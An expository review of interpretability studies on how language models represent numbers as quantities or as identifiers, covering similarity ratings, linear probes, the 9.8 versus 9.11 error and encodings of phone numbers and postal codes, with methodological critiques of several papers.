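A unit such as "minutes" shows that the number before it is a quantity, but many numbers in text are not quantities. In "911 bricks", 911 is a quantity, close to 912 and far from 91. In "call 911", it is a label for the American emergency services, and its closeness to 912 doesn't matter. When a programmer asks for the length of "911", it is a string of three characters.

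A label of this kind is called an identifier, and its magnitude is useless. There is no reason to average two telephone numbers or ask which is larger. Identifiers can still have structure in their digits. In the United States, for example, the first digit of a postal code indicates a region, and the first three digits of a telephone number indicate an area. Llama 3 has a single token for 911, so any difference in how it treats these uses has to come from the surrounding text.

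### Ratings between number and string

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers compared the ratings with edit distance and with a version of log distance that can't exceed 1:

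d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|).

This distance is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, apart from a tiny constant added to handle zero. The two distances give 911 very different neighbours.

| Number compared with 911 | Edit distance | Log distance, this version |
|---|---|---|
| 912 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 899 | 3 | 0.013 |
| 811 | 1 | 0.110 |
| 91 | 1 | 0.900 |

They converted both distances to similarities, put everything on a common scale and fitted

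rating = α + β · (edit similarity) + γ · (log similarity).

They also repeated the ratings with the numbers written as int(911) or str(911), which is how programmers mark a value as an integer or a string. The next table gives the average R squared for each prompt, and its last two columns give the weights estimated from those averages. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the ratings with log and edit similarity, and ρ is the correlation between the two similarities, then γ = (r₁ − ρr₂)/(1 − ρ²) and β = (r₂ − ρr₁)/(1 − ρ²). The R squared values imply a ρ of about 0.16 for all three prompts.

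| Prompt | R², both | R², log only | R², edit only | Weight of log (γ) | Weight of edit (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| int() | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| str() | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Naming the type in the prompt shifts the weights in the expected direction, but numerical distance and edit distance both matter under every prompt. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that the models represent the digits partly as a number and partly as a string, with the two entangled. The ratings alone don't establish this, because the question is vague and a person might also call 911 and 811 similar because they look alike. The int() prompt is better evidence, since it removes most of the ambiguity and edit distance still adds 0.08 to the R squared.

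The prompt also changed the shape of the similarity grids. GPT-4o's grid had squares along the diagonal under the plain prompt but not under int(), while Claude's had them only under str(). Squares in a grid of year ratings could also depend on the wording of the question, so they would be poor evidence that the model internally represents years in decade blocks.

The researchers chose numbers below 1,000 because, they say, all six models read them as single tokens. This is doubtful for Mixtral, because its relative Mistral 7B splits numbers into digits. It is correct for Llama 3.1. That model's sensitivity to spelling is consistent with the work of Levy and Geva, who read digits from the hidden states of Llama 3.

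In another test, three of the models rated the same numbers written in base 4 or base 8. With base 4, the R squared for edit distance alone rose from 0.11 to 0.37 in Llama-3.1-70B, while that for log distance fell from 0.78 to 0.34. The researchers take this as a sign that the model relies on strings. A simpler explanation may be that the model has trouble working out values in an unfamiliar base, which leaves it little to compare except the digits.

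### Two distances in Llama, and a choice of test tubes

Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one to predict edit distance and the other to predict log distance. Both use the hidden state at layer 25, taken at the colon just before the model's rating. They trained the probes on 9,500 pairs of numbers and tested them on every pair below 500.

| Probe trained for | Correlation with edit distance | Correlation with log distance |
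|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Log distance | 0.39 | 0.92 |

The hidden state therefore contains information about both distances, though the spelling probe is not very accurate. Some of the overlap is expected because the two distances are correlated. As with the year ratings, the probes measure the model's comparison of the numbers rather than how it stores each one.

A final experiment tested whether the mixture leads to wrong decisions. In one example, the target is a compound with a concentration of 785 parts per million, and the model has to choose the closer of two test tubes, at 685 and 791. The wrong option always looks very similar to the target because only the first digit differs, by one. The right option has the same first digit as the target, but the other digits differ.

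| Model | Wrong choices, three digits | Wrong choices, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Marjieh and colleagues count every wrong choice as string bias. But a model that guessed would be wrong half the time, so the small Llama's 47.0% on five-digit numbers looks more like guessing than a preference for matching digits. The two options can also be at similar distances from the target. For a target of 799, the rules allow 699 and 712, which are 100 and 87 away. A control with wrong options at the same distance but with different digits would show how much the matching digits contribute.

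The models' ratings don't predict their errors either. Edit distance alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in those of Llama-3.1-70B, yet GPT-4o made almost no mistakes with the test tubes. Apparently, the resemblance between two written numbers can affect a model's ratings without affecting its decisions about their size.

### Magnitude in set prompts and in papers

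In the test-tube task the number's role is obvious, but scientific papers mix measurements with years, citations, section numbers and equation numbers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tried to read magnitudes in both kinds of text, using linear probes trained to predict a number's base-2 logarithm from the hidden state at its last token.

Their synthetic prompts asked which of two numbers is larger, one in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². On these prompts, a probe on Mistral 7B had an R squared above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%. A probe trained and tested on papers from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, had an R squared of 0.51 and a median error of 19%. Since half of its predictions were within 19% of the true value, the low R squared probably comes from a minority of numbers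 that the probe missed by a wide margin.

Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in papers may occupy different subspaces, or sets of directions in the hidden state, which a single linear probe can't cover. If the badly misread numbers were mostly citations and section numbers, that would support the idea. But the study didn't take the context of the numbers into account, so it didn't test this explanation.

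They also found that a probe can fail even when the numbers keep the same role. A probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R squared of only 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had 0.34 on ordinary decimals. A change of notation alone can therefore hurt a probe about as much as the variety of real papers does. A probe trained on both notations worked well on both, so a direction suitable for both exists, even though training on one notation doesn't find it.

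The study's title refers to a gap between the probes and the models' answers. A second kind of probe used the prompt's final hidden state to predict which number was larger.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct probe predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |

Mistral and Llama 2 almost always named the second number, whatever its size. Comparing the models with the probes is a little unfair, because the probes were trained on labelled pairs while the models saw a single example. Ordinary training on the task raised the average accuracy of the seven open models from 57% to 92%. Also training them to make the comparison between the two numbers easier for a probe to read raised it to 95%, although Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse.

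A probe might read the value 911 from an identifier, as in "call 911", as easily as from a quantity, but that wouldn't show that the model treats the emergency number as a quantity.

### The same arrangement in different directions

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, tested more directly whether a number's directions change with its context. They put the numbers from 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, arithmetic, order, and properties such as being odd or prime. For two contexts A and B, they measured

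overlap = (variance of B along A's main directions) / (total variance of B).

In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, the overlap was below 0.2 for most pairs of contexts. It was highest, at 0.36 to 0.42, for sentences about the next and previous numbers. When the researchers allowed a linear map between the contexts, the correlations were usually 0.8 to 0.9. They conclude that the numbers keep the same arrangement but occupy different directions in each context. Juan and colleagues found something similar for sums in text and in images.

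This makes the suggestion about scientific papers more plausible, since a probe fitted to one set of directions would miss the others. It also means a failed probe doesn't establish a separate feature family, because the same code may have been rotated. The evidence is limited, however, because Hu and colleagues used nine numbers and five sentences per context, and a linear map can easily produce high correlations with so few examples. Differences in wording between the five sentences also add to the variance, which could lower the overlap. None of the sentences used a number as a label, as in "room 3" or "bus 3".

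The separation looks much less clean for dates and measurements that a model has to recall from a name. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, trained probes for facts such as a person's birth year, the year they started work, and a place's area and population. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for the year people started work predicted their birth years better than the birth-year probe did.

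Birth year and the start of work are closely related, so the researchers measured each probe's correlation with one date after controlling for the other. The probe for the start of work had a correlation above 0.4 with birth year but below 0.2 with the start of work, so it mostly tracked birth year.

Takagi and colleagues also put unrelated questions and answers before the target question. The model's answer moved towards the average of the earlier answers, especially with more examples and in smaller models. The earlier answers also shifted the value that a probe read from the hidden state. This is consistent with the proposal in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) that models may have directions for general numerical ranges instead of one direction per attribute. In that paper, interventions on one attribute often changed others. All these attributes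 are dates or quantities, so the overlap between them doesn't show how a model would treat a telephone number.

### 9.8 and 9.11

Some language models answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. This is wrong for decimals, but the same characters have other uses in which 9.11 comes after 9.8.

| Reading | Larger or later | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal number | 9.8 | 9.80 is more than 9.11 |
| Software version | 9.11 | the eleventh release follows the eighth |
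| Date, month first | 9.11 | 11 September follows 8 September |
| Chapter and verse | 9.11 | verse 11 follows verse 8 |

The error could therefore come from choosing the wrong role for the number. Ni instead attributes it to tokenization, because many tokenizers split 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and the model then compares 11 with 9 or 8. But the error also occurs without a token for 11. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints an answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which receives each digit as a separate token, and the model makes the same mistake by arguing that 11 is greater than 8. A digit code doesn't explain the error either, because comparing the first decimal digits, 1 and 8, gives the right answer. The model must at some point have treated 11 as a whole number.

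Researchers at Transluce, which produced the automatic neuron descriptions of Choi and colleagues, examined this error in Llama 3.1 8B in 2024. The descriptions let a user search for neurons by topic and then strengthen or suppress them. A neuron labelled for verses or dates would be an obvious candidate for the cause, but the label alone wouldn't show that the model had read 9.11 as a verse. The neurons labelled for years, for example, turned out to contribute to ordinary sums.

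Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the instruction-tuned version of the model in more detail. He reports that Llama always answered wrongly when the prompt had the form "Q: … A:" and always answered correctly when the wording was plainer. When he copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful prompt into the failing one, the answer became correct. Copying in the other direction produced the error.

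He then used an SAE to compare 20 active latents from each prompt. The two prompts shared 2 latents at layer 7 and 16 at layer 10. He sorted those at layer 10 into numerical latents, such as a "magnitude comparator" and a "decimal handler", and format latents. Two of the format latents, labelled as question and answer detectors, were 1.5 and 1.6 times as active in the failing prompt. He attributes the failure to the format latents overriding the numerical ones.

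Even if this is right, "format" here means the layout of the prompt, and the latents don't separate decimals from versions or dates. Sandoval also acknowledges that he labelled the latents by when they are active and did not test what each one does.

The study has more serious problems:

- The appendix gives "Q: Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11? A:" as the prompt that works, although the main text says that this form always fails.
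- The 1,000 repetitions used a temperature of zero, a setting at which the model should give the same answer every time, so they amount to little more than one observation.
- Another table reports error rates such as 95% and 85% from ten runs per model, which can only give multiples of 10%.
- The repair is said to need any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads, while odd-numbered heads never help. The numbering of heads within a layer is largely arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason why training would sort them this way.

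Sandoval tried five pairs of decimals, and Llama made the error on only two of them, 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11. He treats this as a side issue, but it may be the most useful result. The intervention didn't fix the error on 10.9 and 10.11. Llama compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both formats, although a model that read decimals as version numbers should have got that pair wrong too. Yuchi and colleagues likewise report perfect accuracy when both numbers were in the same notation. Perhaps 9.11 is a special case because of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but five pairs are too few to tell.

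### Telephone numbers, postal codes and product numbers

No published study appears to directly measure how language models encode telephone numbers, postal codes, product codes or hashes (long strings that software computes to identify a file). The evidence on identifiers is indirect, and most of it concerns what models write or what they have memorized.

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found 190 telephone numbers in GPT-2's output that did not occur in its training data. Most followed the North American format of 10 or 11 digits. In four cases GPT-2 also wrote a number partly in letters, as companies do in advertisements, and each time it gave the wrong digits for the letters. GPT-2 had evidently learned the layout of telephone numbers but not which letters correspond to which keys. To produce the layout, the model only needs to track its position in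 the number.

*DEPN* (2023) searched a model for neurons tied to private data it had memorized. In one experiment with 20 telephone numbers, switching off these neurons made the model less likely to leak the true numbers. The effect was larger in models that had trained for longer and memorized more. These neurons help the model reproduce particular strings, as other neurons might for a memorized sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model represents different telephone numbers with shared features.

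Postal codes seem to offer a better case, because their digits carry geographic information. *CAVIAR* (2024) used an OpenAI embedding model to turn American postal codes into vectors and predict spending in each area. The vectors worked about as well as a table of geographic data. However, the input was text such as "10001 New York, NY", so the model could have relied on the place name alone. Repeating the test with only the five digits would show what the code itself contributes.

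*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. One expert's label covers technical terms and identifiers in code, configuration files and metadata, and another's covers words that describe scale, quantity or magnitude. The first label may have nothing to do with numbers, because an identifier in code is usually a variable name, so the two labels are only weak evidence that models separate numbers used as identifiers from quantities.

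Neuronpedia lists a latent in the smallest GPT-2 that looks more relevant. It has two automatic labels, and nobody has scored either. One is "numerical references or identifiers, particularly those associated with model or product numbers", and the other describes dates or numbers that begin with 87. The latent's top tokens are 87, 37, 57, 67, 177 and 77, which all end in 7.

The latent's position in the network is also evidence against the first label. Its dictionary takes as input GPT-2's hidden state before the first layer, which encodes only the token and its position in the text. The vector for 87 is therefore the same in a product number as in "87 bricks" at the same position, so the latent can't be responding to the number's role. It is more likely another last-digit latent, with a label that reflects the kinds of text in which 87 happened to appear.
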